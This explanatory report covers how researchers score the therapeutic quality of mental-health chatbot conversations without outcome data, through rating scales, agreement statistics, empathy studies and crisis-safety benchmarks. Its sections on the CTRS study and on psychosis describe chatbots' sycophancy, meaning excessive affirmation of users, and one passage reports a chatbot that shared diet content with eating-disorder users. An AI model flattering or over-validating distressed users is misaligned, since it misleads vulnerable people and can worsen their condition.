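# Measuring therapeutic quality in AI conversations without clinical outcome data

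## What therapeutic quality means and why outcome data are missing

In research on AI conversations, therapeutic quality means how well a chatbot's responses serve a person who comes to it in distress. The term covers both products sold as therapy and general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people bring their troubles to both. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. Almost nobody records whether these people feel better afterwards, so developers and researchers score the conversations instead.

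Suppose a developer must choose which of two versions of a chatbot to release. She has 10,000 transcripts, half from each version, and no follow-up with any of the users. Version A asks more questions and suggests exercises. Version B is warmer, and people talk to it for longer. She can pay clinicians to read a sample or have another language model grade the whole set overnight. Either method would give her a score for each version, but the transcripts don't show which version left people better off.

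### Process, immediate effect and lasting outcome

The transcripts do contain the process of each conversation, including what the chatbot wrote, how the user replied, and which techniques came up and how clumsily they were used. Raters need only the text to judge process. *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an item from the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a test in which experts rate possible replies to a client from −3 to +3. In this item, the client says their thoughts are so terrible that they could never tell anybody. One reply, in which the helper claims to be a trained professional who can be objective, received an average rating of −2.14. Another, which reflects back that the client seems to expect other people to be shocked, received +2.14. The experts drew a large and fairly confident distinction between the two replies without any data on how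 the client felt afterward.

Therapeutic process has more than one level, because a chatbot can produce fluent therapeutic language without delivering a treatment as its designers intended. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* centres its evaluation on this distinction.

The immediate effect is how the person feels when the conversation ends. A transcript sometimes shows some sign of it ("thanks, that helped"), but people also say thank you out of politeness, and those who leave annoyed often leave without saying anything. The lasting outcome is a measured change in symptoms, functioning or wellbeing over the following weeks or months. A proxy measure is any score that researchers use because they did not measure the outcome.

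A conversation's immediate effect can be better or worse than its lasting outcome. Reassurance may calm an anxious person tonight but bring them back for more tomorrow. Talking about something they have avoided for years may feel awful and still do them good. Some evidence also suggests that short-term benefits fade. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites 2024 work by Zhong and colleagues in which chatbots produced short-term improvements but had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months.

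### How researchers measure an outcome

Outcome data mostly come from short questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Four recur in this field. *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9* (Arrona-Gómez, Godino-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, which were both based on the diagnostic criteria psychiatrists used at the time. The WHO-5 (WHO, 2024) measures wellbeing and never mentions illness. The Outcome Rating Scale (ORS) measures how life is going more generally. In *The effectiveness of goal setting and monitoring in school‐based humanistic counselling* (Duncan, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), teenagers completed it by marking a point on each of four ten-centimetre lines.

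| Questionnaire | What the person rates | Period | Total score | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, such as little interest or pleasure in doing things | Last two weeks | 0–27, higher is worse | 10 or more: probable major depression |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Last two weeks | 0–21, higher is worse | 10 or more: probable generalised anxiety disorder |
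| WHO-5 | Five positive statements, such as having felt calm and relaxed | Last two weeks | 0–25, multiplied by four to give 0–100; higher is better | Below 50 out of 100: poor wellbeing |
| ORS | Personal wellbeing, close relationships, social life, life overall | Past week | 0–40, higher is better | 28 or less at ages 13–17: clinical range |

*Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* gives five points as a clinically relevant change on the PHQ-9. Duncan and colleagues count a change of six or more points on the ORS as reliable, meaning larger than measurement error would produce.

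The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so someone who fills it in five minutes after a chatbot conversation of perhaps half an hour is mostly describing the time before it. To detect an effect, researchers need one reading from before the conversation and another from some weeks later. They also can't simply have the chatbot ask the questions in its own words, because the evidence for these forms comes from fixed wording in a fixed order. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that when an LLM paraphrases or reorders the items, its scores remain provisional until someone has compared them with the standard form.

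### Why the outcomes are missing

Most chatbot use doesn't allow even two measurements of the same person. Someone may type for twenty minutes, close the app and never return, or return under another account, and nobody took a baseline. Outside researchers are in an even worse position. Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026) built their own research platform because, as they write in *Cloze*, consumer chatbots give researchers little experimental control and inconsistent data export.

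Privacy also makes outcome data hard to collect. To follow up with a user, a company must keep a contact address attached to a record of what that person said about their marriage or their wish to die. Many users chose a chatbot because they believed it kept no such link to their name. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of LLMs in mental health, lists ethical, legal and privacy constraints among the reasons that randomised studies in clinical settings are hard to run. Companies also have little reason to collect the data. Most of those offering "therapy" state in the fine print that they provide no clinical service, as Dwyer and colleagues point out, and so avoid the rules that would require clinical evidence.

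Dropout also leaves gaps in outcome data. In the school counselling trial by Duncan and colleagues, 13 of 68 young people (19%) left early, even with a counsellor in the room handing them the form. Because the counsellors used the ORS at every session, the researchers could take the score from the last session attended as the endpoint. A chatbot that surveys its users only at the end has no earlier score to use. Users who stop coming may have recovered or may have given up on the chatbot, and if many gave up, an average over those who stayed will overstate how well it works.

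Even if the developer had before-and-after scores and they improved, she would still need a comparison group. People look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many of them would feel somewhat better a month later whatever they did. Of 27 studies of LLM-based agents in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, 18 had no control group and 15 had fewer than 50 participants. The developer has an advantage over most academics because she can randomly assign new users to A or B at almost no cost. This would make the two groups comparable, but she would still need an outcome to compare them on.

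The last obstacle is that models change faster than trials can be completed and published. The trial of Therabot, Dartmouth College's generative therapy chatbot, ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment, analysis and publication. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* warns that a new version of a model can partly or wholly invalidate an evaluation of the old one. It gives the example of Tessa, a scripted chatbot for eating disorders that was upgraded to generative AI, allegedly without the researchers' knowledge, and began sharing diet content with users. Any evidence the researchers had gathered on the scripted version no longer described the chatbot people were using. Readers often cannot tell which version a study evaluated. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies in which 99.3% evaluated closed models without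 enough detail to identify the version.

### What the 16% figure counts

Papers on this gap repeatedly cite the finding that only 16% of LLM mental health chatbot studies have tested clinical efficacy. It comes from *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots*, a systematic review by Hua, Siddals and colleagues published in *World Psychiatry* in October 2025. *Cloze*, by Flathers and colleagues, summarises the review and shares two authors with it. The review covered 160 chatbot studies published between 2020 and 2024. LLM-based systems made up a negligible share of new studies before 2023 and 45% in 2024.

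*TherapyProbe* (2026) describes the three tiers behind that count, from lowest to highest: bench testing with scripted scenarios, pilots with human participants, and efficacy trials that measure symptoms. Bench tests accounted for 77% of the LLM studies, which leaves about 7% for pilots.

The 16% is a share of published studies, so it doesn't show what proportion of chatbots on the market have evidence behind them. A study counts toward the 16% if it measured symptoms, whether or not they improved. The figure covers studies only through 2024. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* describes it as the share of chatbot "interventions" that have had "rigorous" testing, which is a different and stronger claim.

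Other reviews that selected studies differently found a similar pattern. *It's Not Only Attention We Need* found that 4 of 55 papers assessed treatment-related outcomes, and only 2 of those included diagnosed patients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found 66 studies in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used vignettes or simulations and 7 were prospective, meaning that they collected data in real time or had people interact with the model live. This review excludes self-help use and fine-tuned systems, so it misses some of the trials that did measure outcomes. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) counted 286 studies across health care as a whole. In 137 of them, people served only as raters or sources of comparison material, or were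 not involved at all.

### Reliability and validity

Without outcomes, the developer has to lean on a score, and a score can be good in one respect and worthless in another. Reliability is consistency: a second rater, or the same rater next week, gives the same conversation about the same score. Construct validity is whether the score measures the quality it is named after. Predictive validity is whether it forecasts the outcome it stands in for. (Accepting a measure in place of an outcome altogether, as a surrogate endpoint, takes stronger evidence than any of these.)

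A score can easily be reliable without measuring therapeutic quality. Suppose the developer scores empathy by counting how often the chatbot writes "that sounds really hard". Two computers will return identical counts for all 10,000 transcripts, so reliability is perfect. But a version that pasted the phrase into every message would get a very high empathy score, and there is no reason to expect its users to be less depressed a month later.

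When Arrona-Gómez and colleagues tested their translated questionnaires on 3,364 doctors and nurses, the items within each form were closely related, with internal consistency between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They still claimed only partial support for construct validity, and they had no diagnostic interviews to check the scores against. Scores on the depression and anxiety forms correlated at 0.75 to 0.78. The researchers saw this as a good sign because the two conditions overlap, but it could also mean that both forms largely measure the same general distress. They could not test predictive validity because each person answered only once.

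Poor reliability does put a ceiling on the rest. Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome measure)

The PHQ-9 has a test–retest reliability of 0.84, according to *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*. If a quality rating has a reliability of 0.5 and its true correlation with the PHQ-9 is 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.26.

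### Kappa, the ICC and rank correlation

Raw agreement between raters is a poor guide to reliability. Take two clinicians who each read the same 100 conversations and call 90 of them safe. They agree on 84. Those totals fix everything else:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. If each handed out their 90 "safe" labels at random, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for 82% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

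κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18 ≈ 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is so low here because, as the table shows, the two clinicians flagged 18 conversations between them but both flagged only 2 of those, where chance alone would have given 1. A third clinician who called every conversation safe without reading it would match each of them on 90 of the 100 conversations, more than the two match each other, but would have a kappa of 0.

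Kappa depends on how common each category is. If both clinicians had called half the conversations safe, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. In safety work the category that matters is usually rare, so it makes sense to report the whole table alongside kappa. If every item receives the same code, chance-corrected agreement can't be estimated. This happened to Wang and colleagues, who used Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, and had 100% agreement on five of their coding categories. A high kappa also needs careful interpretation. Golden and Aboujaoude describe one chatbot evaluation with a kappa of 0.8 whose raters included the people who had generated the conversations.

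For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations rather than from raters and noise. An ICC of 0.5 means that half the variation comes from raters and noise. The figure can change a lot depending on whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it applies to one rater or the mean of several. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, the difference counts as error in an ICC for absolute agreement but not in one for consistency. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so if a single rater's scores have an ICC of 0.5, the mean of four raters' scores has an ICC of 0.8. Readers therefore need to know which ICC a paper computed to interpret a reported value of 0.8.

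Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, compares only the order of scores, not their values. If clinicians give four chatbots 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a language model gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although no scores match. The model's scores would correctly identify the best of the four, but a rule such as "release anything above 6" would release them all, though clinicians scored none above 4. Even a high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the model will identify the best chatbot. Suppose the developer has to choose between versions A and B, which clinicians rank as the best two in a field of five. If the model swaps A and B but otherwise matches the clinicians' ranking, Spearman's rho is still 0.9, even though the model picks the wrong version.

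## Choosing what to score and on which scale

The developer has to decide what two clinicians should score before she can check whether they agree. Researchers have mostly picked from five candidates. Fidelity is how closely a counsellor follows the treatment model. Therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and counsellor and their agreement on goals and tasks. Empathy, in this literature, usually means how well a reply shows understanding of the other person's feelings. Safety covers how the chatbot responds when someone mentions suicide, self-harm or a loss of contact with reality. The fifth candidate is the user's own rating of the session.

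Fidelity combines adherence, which is whether the counsellor used the prescribed techniques, and competence, which is how skilfully they used them with a particular person. A chatbot can be good at one and poor at the other. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* evaluated a chatbot that helps people plan activities likely to lift their mood. Ten psychotherapists rated its sessions on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, which was made for that treatment. The chatbot showed good adherence because it reliably went through the phases of the treatment. It was weaker at checking whether an activity was feasible for the person, which is part of competence.

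### Three scales from human therapy

Much of the research on AI therapy uses the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which Young and Beck published in 1980. It rates competence in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Researchers don't always distinguish competence from adherence. *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), which presents synthetic counselling sessions with students, describes the CTRS as a measure of competence but reports the scores under "CBT adherence".

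The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is for a different kind of counselling. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor tries to draw out a person's own reasons for a change they are undecided about, such as drinking less. Much of the skill lies in reflections, which are statements that give back what the person said or meant. A simple reflection stays close to their words, and a complex one adds meaning they had hinted at. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the comparison of AI with therapists to this kind of counselling.

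The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) asks about the relationship, and in its best-known form the client fills it in.

| | CTRS | MITI (version 4) | WAI (short form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | An observer who knows CBT | A trained coder | The client; therapist and observer versions also exist |
| What they rate | A whole session | A 20-minute segment of a session | The working relationship so far |
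| Items | 11: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, pacing, guided discovery, focus on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, use of CBT techniques, homework | Four overall ratings (cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership, empathy) and counts of ten behaviours, including questions and both kinds of reflection | 12: four each on goals, tasks and bond |
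| Scoring | Each item 0–6, added up to a total of 0–66 | Overall ratings 1–5, averaged in pairs; counts turned into ratios and percentages; no grand total | Each item 1–5, added up to a total of 12–60 |

The CTRS has written descriptions for its even-numbered scores, and *CCD-CBT* (2026) instructs its raters to choose an odd number when a session falls between two descriptions. By convention, a total of 40 marks a competent session. The MITI manual also has thresholds, but for separate indices. For example, one reflection per question counts as fair practice and two as good.

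### One exchange on two scales

Suppose a user tells the developer's chatbot that she has to give a talk on Thursday, and that she knows she will freeze and everyone will see she is a fraud. Version A replies, "You're dreading Thursday. What should we work on tonight, the talk or the feeling of being a fraud?" She picks the talk, because she froze during one last year. Version A asks, "How many talks have you given since then, and how did they go?"

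Version B answers the same opening message with "You're dreading Thursday, and being found out scares you more than the talk does." When she says she froze during a talk last year, Version B replies, "One bad morning has followed you around for a year. Is it worse at night?"

The CTRS includes items for agenda and guided discovery. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) describes agenda-setting as listing the session's tasks and making sure they get done, and guided discovery as helping patients assess data from their own lives. A rater might give version A a 3 for agenda because it let the user choose a topic but went no further. Version A's question about later talks prompts her to look for evidence against her own prediction, which might earn a 4 for guided discovery. Version B set no agenda and did not test her prediction. The MITI ratio,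 by contrast, only requires a coder to count.

| | CTRS agenda (0–6) | CTRS guided discovery (0–6) | Reflections ÷ questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3 | 4 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Version B | 0 | 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2.0 |

Version A wins easily on the CTRS items, while on the MITI ratio it misses the threshold for fair practice and version B reaches the one for good. The question about later talks accounts for a lot of this. It is the main reason for version A's mark on guided discovery, and it also halves version A's ratio. (A strict coder might file the question about tonight's topic under "seeking collaboration", another MITI behaviour. That would lift version A to 1.0, still behind.)

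The disagreement would remain even if raters saw far more than two replies, as real raters would, because the two treatments require different things of a counsellor. A longer transcript might still show that version A does nothing useful with the answer. The developer has no basis for choosing between the scales if she hasn't decided which treatment her chatbot is supposed to deliver, or whether it is delivering one at all.

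### What breaks when the counsellor is an AI

Most people who bring a problem to a chatbot haven't signed up for treatment. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) lists difficult relationships, everyday stress and supporting someone they care about among the things they want help with. Nobody sets an agenda for these conversations or expects homework afterward.

The therapist scales assume that a session includes an agenda and homework. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) reproduces a version of the cognitive therapy scale for psychosis, in which one homework item is whether the therapist explicitly reviewed the previous week's homework. In a first conversation, there is none to review. Scoring agenda and homework can greatly lower a total. If a chatbot earns a 4 on nine of the CTRS items and 0 on these two, it totals 36 and falls short of the competence threshold, although a 4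 on all eleven would have given it 44. It could lose those eight points in a good conversation that needed neither an agenda nor homework, such as one about a sister's wedding.

Some researchers score only part of the CTRS. *DMT-CBT* (2026) keeps six items that raters can reliably observe in generated dialogues: understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, guided discovery, focus and strategy. But these may be the items on which all language models score well. When GPT-4o rated 100 of the synthetic sessions in *Psy-Chronicle*, the same six averaged 5.60 out of 6, which leaves almost no room to tell a good session from a better one. Agenda and homework averaged 4.00 and feedback 3.50. The high scores could also come from a lenient rater, and the researchers wrote their own item descriptions instead of using the manual. Even so, a six-item CTRS score is not directly comparable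 with a published eleven-item score.

*TherapyGym* (2026) takes another approach, breaking each item into smaller behaviours that a rater can check, such as whether the therapist links thoughts, emotions and behaviours, or gives a concrete task. Checkable behaviours can still fail to match what the item was meant to measure. For instance, one agenda entry is that the therapist checks what the patient wants from the session. Its example contrasts a purely validating reply with one that offers to break the problem down and give some perspective. The second gets credit for signalling structure, but neither reply asks the patient what they want.

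A deeper problem with the WAI is that its items assume the client is working with another person. One bond item asks whether the client believes that the therapist likes them. A user who finds a chatbot very helpful may answer no because it is software, while another user with the same experience may answer yes because it sounds friendly. An outside rater can't settle the matter from the text. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (2025) cites research in which even trained psychotherapists could not reliably tell therapy conversations led by artificial agents from those led by humans. An observer might well score the bond the same in both, even though the user knows which one they are talking to.

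Graupensperger (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, warns against interpreting alliance with an AI using benchmarks for human therapists. That seems right, so a developer can compare version A with version B on the WAI but shouldn't claim that either has formed "a human-level alliance". In *DMT-CBT*, a language model filled in the WAI after reading the dialogue, so no one in the relationship rated it.

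### A chatbot's sessions on the full CTRS

*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) applied the full scale, under its other name, the Cognitive Therapy Scale, to conversations with real people. Sixty-five young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one session of CBT with a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, and that each session lasted 30 minutes. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation in the background, and steered the chatbot from making a connection to understanding the problem, trying an intervention and finishing politely. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts.

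The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 out of 66, and it reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. For comparison, the researchers pooled earlier studies that had scored human therapists on the same scale and found an average of 40.3. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations and was statistically significant. The therapists' average is barely above the threshold, so many sessions with human therapists would presumably miss it too.

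How the chatbot compares with therapists depends heavily on which human studies go into the benchmark. Herbener and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot and the six studies with the best methods, but the chatbot scored about half a standard deviation higher than the five of medium quality. It scored lower in the overall comparison with all seventeen studies, so that deficit must come from the other six, in which therapists evidently received much higher scores. Different research teams seem to use the same 0-to-6 scale rather differently, which makes any borrowed human average an unreliable benchmark.

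The total also combines different kinds of skill. According to Dolan, the chatbot did better than human practitioners on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but had trouble with specific skills: finding key beliefs, guiding discovery, and fitting the intervention to the person. A technically sound counsellor with a cold manner could also score 38. A developer would need to fix different things in each case, so she should report the items separately.

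The raters knew they were reading an AI's responses, and they applied a scale designed for audio or video to plain text, which has no tone of voice. Herbener told Dolan that chatbots may need entirely new forms of assessment that account for tendencies such as sycophancy, or affirming the user too much. This is a serious gap in the CTRS, which has no item for excessive agreement because therapists rarely agree with everything a client believes. In a transcript, such agreement can pass for warmth.

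Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, used the CTRS and found a more favorable result. Their company, Limbic, makes a clinical reasoning layer that is added to a general language model. In their trial, 227 participants had a live session with a language model alone, a model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist, and 22 clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Models with the layer scored higher than the therapists and 43% higher than the models alone. The blinding and the live human comparison make this a stronger design than comparison with a borrowed average, although the company was testing its own product. Unlike the clinicians, the participants rated the AI about the same as the human therapists.

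The number of sessions matters as well as the number of raters. In the study that the American Psychiatric Association reported in 2025, 75 mental health professionals and trainees used the CTRS to compare one ChatGPT transcript with one from a human therapist. The human scored better, as Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) also reported. With 75 raters, the average score for each transcript should be quite precise, but another session by either ChatGPT or the therapist might have scored differently.

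### Empathy without a tested scale

Chatbots look best when researchers score empathy. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two on real patients' messages. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic. The reviewers could pool 13 studies, all of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and ChatGPT's average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would have a 73% chance of being rated more empathic than a randomly chosen reply from a professional.

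Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated measures. Eight used a single question with five possible answers. The wording varied from "empathetic or friendly" in one study to "empathy or bedside manner" in another. Friendliness is easier to produce than understanding, and a hurried rater might reward a kind opening sentence regardless of what followed. One study counted empathic statements instead of asking for a rating, and found that dermatologists made more than the AI did.

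The exception used the Consultation and Relational Empathy measure (CARE), a validated ten-item questionnaire with a total between 10 and 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists, or 0.15 standard deviations, equivalent to a 54% chance in the same draw. This result doesn't establish that a validated scale removes the advantage, because the study also used the older GPT-3.5, whose results on unvalidated scales ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of dermatologists to 1.91 in favour of the chatbot. The field therefore has one modest estimate from a validated scale and many large, widely varying estimates from unvalidated ones.

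Length probably accounts for some of the scatter. In a study of messages to plastic surgeons, ChatGPT's full replies beat the surgeons' and its brief replies did not differ significantly from them. The pooled studies also differ from the developer's transcripts. Most of the messages were medical or administrative, and only one study was about mental health support. Nearly all of the studies rated one-off replies, but a reply that sounds understanding once may sound canned when repeated. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) criticise counselling research for the same reason in *Therapy as an NLP Task*. Language models had outperformed humans at writing a single empathetic response, but few people had looked at whole sessions.

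### Asking the user

Every rater in the review by Howcroft and colleagues was an observer who had neither asked the question nor answered it. The obvious remedy is to ask users to rate their own conversations. Users also know that they are talking to a machine, which can affect their ratings. The review mentions a study of online emotional support in which AI-assisted replies got higher empathy ratings only until the recipients learned that AI was involved.

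Graupensperger collected such ratings for a chatbot made by Spring Health, the company he works for. The chatbot offered general support with no set treatment, and 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression were paid to use it for two weeks. Alliance ratings after a week were just above the midpoint of the scale, but only about 40% of participants agreed that the replies were helpful for their mental health. Fewer than 10% strongly agreed that they liked using the app, and many complained that it was repetitive.

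The alliance scores correlated at 0.81 with scores for acceptability, meaning how much people liked, trusted and felt able to use the app. If both questionnaires had a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.9 by the formula in the previous section. It is hard to argue that scores this closely related measure different things, and the alliance items may have mostly captured whether people liked the product. People who felt validated tended to give higher alliance scores, but a first impression of feeling heard and validated was not significantly related to improvement in symptoms.

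A user's rating is still the only candidate that contains information from outside the transcript. Users can report that the advice was useless to them because they work nights, or that a question upset them, even when nothing in the transcript shows it. The developer should therefore collect ratings, and should ask separately whether users liked the conversation, felt understood and got something useful, because a single star rating would combine all three.

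### Why warmth and safety need separate scores

A warm reply can leave out what a person in danger needs. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), produced for the company Scale AI, tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. Each conversation has its own rubric, with an average of around ten yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its final reply earns. In a sample rubric, acknowledging the person's pain without endorsing their hopelessness has a weight of 12, and giving the number of the 988 crisis line has a weight of 18. If those were the only two criteria, a kind reply without the number would score 12/30, or 40%, and a curt reply with it would score 60%.

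The criteria fall under seven dimensions, and the median model did very differently on them.

| Dimension | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassionate engagement | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifies the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Says it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

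Several models passed more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation (giving the person concrete steps to reduce their distress). Averaging the two scores would hide the weakness in de-escalation. Older safety tests, which check only that the model refused or said nothing harmful, would miss it too.

Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model had clearly recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource that the clinicians had specified. In most of these failures, the model gave a suicidal user incomplete or generic guidance rather than no referral. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Some failures occurred because only the final reply is scored. In 21% of the multi-turn cases, the model had mentioned a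 route to help earlier and did not repeat it.

A clinician might dispute some of the choices in the rubrics. A language model wrote the first drafts from a fixed list of seven dimensions, so nearly every conversation has a criterion for saying that the chatbot is not a clinician, whether or not saying so would help that person. Long replies also score higher. The top model's replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 across all the models, and that model drops to seventh place after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes words, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 of them, and no criterion covers that. Rein and colleagues do not claim that the scores track real-world harm, and they found only a weak link between the scores and clinicians' overall judgment of a reply.

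Other safety evaluations use different rubrics and cover different risks. VERA-MH, a suicide-risk evaluation from Bentley and her co-authors, applies one rubric to every conversation rather than a new one to each. That makes scores easier to compare across conversations but less sensitive to what each person needed. The research organisation Transluce tracked 14 behaviours over more than 50,000 simulated conversations that also covered psychosis and mania. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggle with ambiguous requests, such as role-play about suicide. A safety score that covers only open disclosures would show the improvement but not the remaining problem.

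### Matching the scale to the conversation

The developer's 10,000 transcripts will contain several kinds of conversation, so she should sort them by type before anyone scores them. How strongly these scales predict outcomes and whether a language model can apply them reliably are separate questions.

| Type of conversation | Main score | Who gives it | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured CBT, one session or several | CTRS, all 11 items, reported separately as well as in total | Clinicians who know CBT | Mark the review of earlier homework as not applicable in a first session |
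| Another defined treatment, such as behavioural activation | The fidelity scale for that treatment | Clinicians trained in it | Separate adherence from competence |
| Someone undecided about a change, such as drinking less | MITI | Trained coders | The ratio penalises questions that CBT would reward |
| Repeated use of one chatbot over weeks | WAI | The user | Compare versions of the chatbot with each other, not with human therapists |
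| Everyday support: a breakup, stress at work, worry about a friend | A rubric written for that kind of conversation, plus a validated empathy measure such as CARE | Clinicians for the rubric, the user for empathy | Leave out agenda and homework; check whether longer replies score higher |
| Open or hinted thoughts of suicide or self-harm | The seven dimensions used by Rein and colleagues, or VERA-MH from Bentley | Clinicians, or a judge tested against them | Never average with warmth; check that resources fit the user's country |
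| Possible psychosis or mania | Separate behaviours, as in the evaluation by Transluce | Clinicians, or a judge tested against them | High marks for validation may be a warning sign |

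## Whether quality ratings predict outcomes in human counselling

Suppose the developer hires clinicians who know CBT, and they score version A six points higher than version B on the CTRS. She wants to infer that version A's users will be less depressed than version B's a month from now. Almost nobody has tested that inference on chatbots, but psychotherapy researchers have tested it on human counsellors since the late 1970s. In a typical study, raters score the sessions, clients fill in a symptom questionnaire before and after treatment, and the researchers check whether clients with better-rated sessions improved more.

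The result is usually a correlation, r, between rating and improvement. Squaring it gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences in clients' outcomes that the rating accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 explains 9%. It can also help to think of a bet. Pick two clients at random and bet that the one with the better-rated treatment improved more. If ratings and improvement both follow a bell curve, then, with the arcsine in radians,

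chance of winning = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A useless rating wins half of these bets, and a correlation of 0.3 wins about 60%.

### The pooled results

Researchers have pooled these studies for both fidelity and alliance. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) covered 36 studies of fidelity, mostly with adults. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated that work with 62 studies. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence and outcome* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of people aged up to 21. For CBT alone, Power and colleagues cite a small 2014 meta-analysis by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues. The largest meta-analysis is on alliance, *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*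 (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 295 samples with around 30,000 clients.

| Meta-analysis | Rating | Samples | Correlation with outcome (95% interval) | Variance explained | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Adherence | 32 in all | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.04% | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues | Competence | 32 in all | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.5% | 52% |
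| Power and colleagues | Adherence | 37 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.4% | 52% |
| Power and colleagues | Competence | 32 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 2.9% | 55% |
| Power and colleagues | Both combined | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 2.3% | 55% |
| Collyer and colleagues | Adherence, young people | 29 | 0.096 (0.058 to 0.134) | 0.9% | 53% |
| Collyer and colleagues | Competence, young people | 9 | 0.026 (−0.020 to 0.073) | 0.07% | 51% |
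| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | Competence in CBT | 7 studies | 0.24 | 5.8% | 58% |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues | Competence in CBT, depression outcomes | Some of the 7 | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |
| Flückiger and colleagues | Alliance | 295 | 0.278 (0.256 to 0.299) | 7.7% | 59% |

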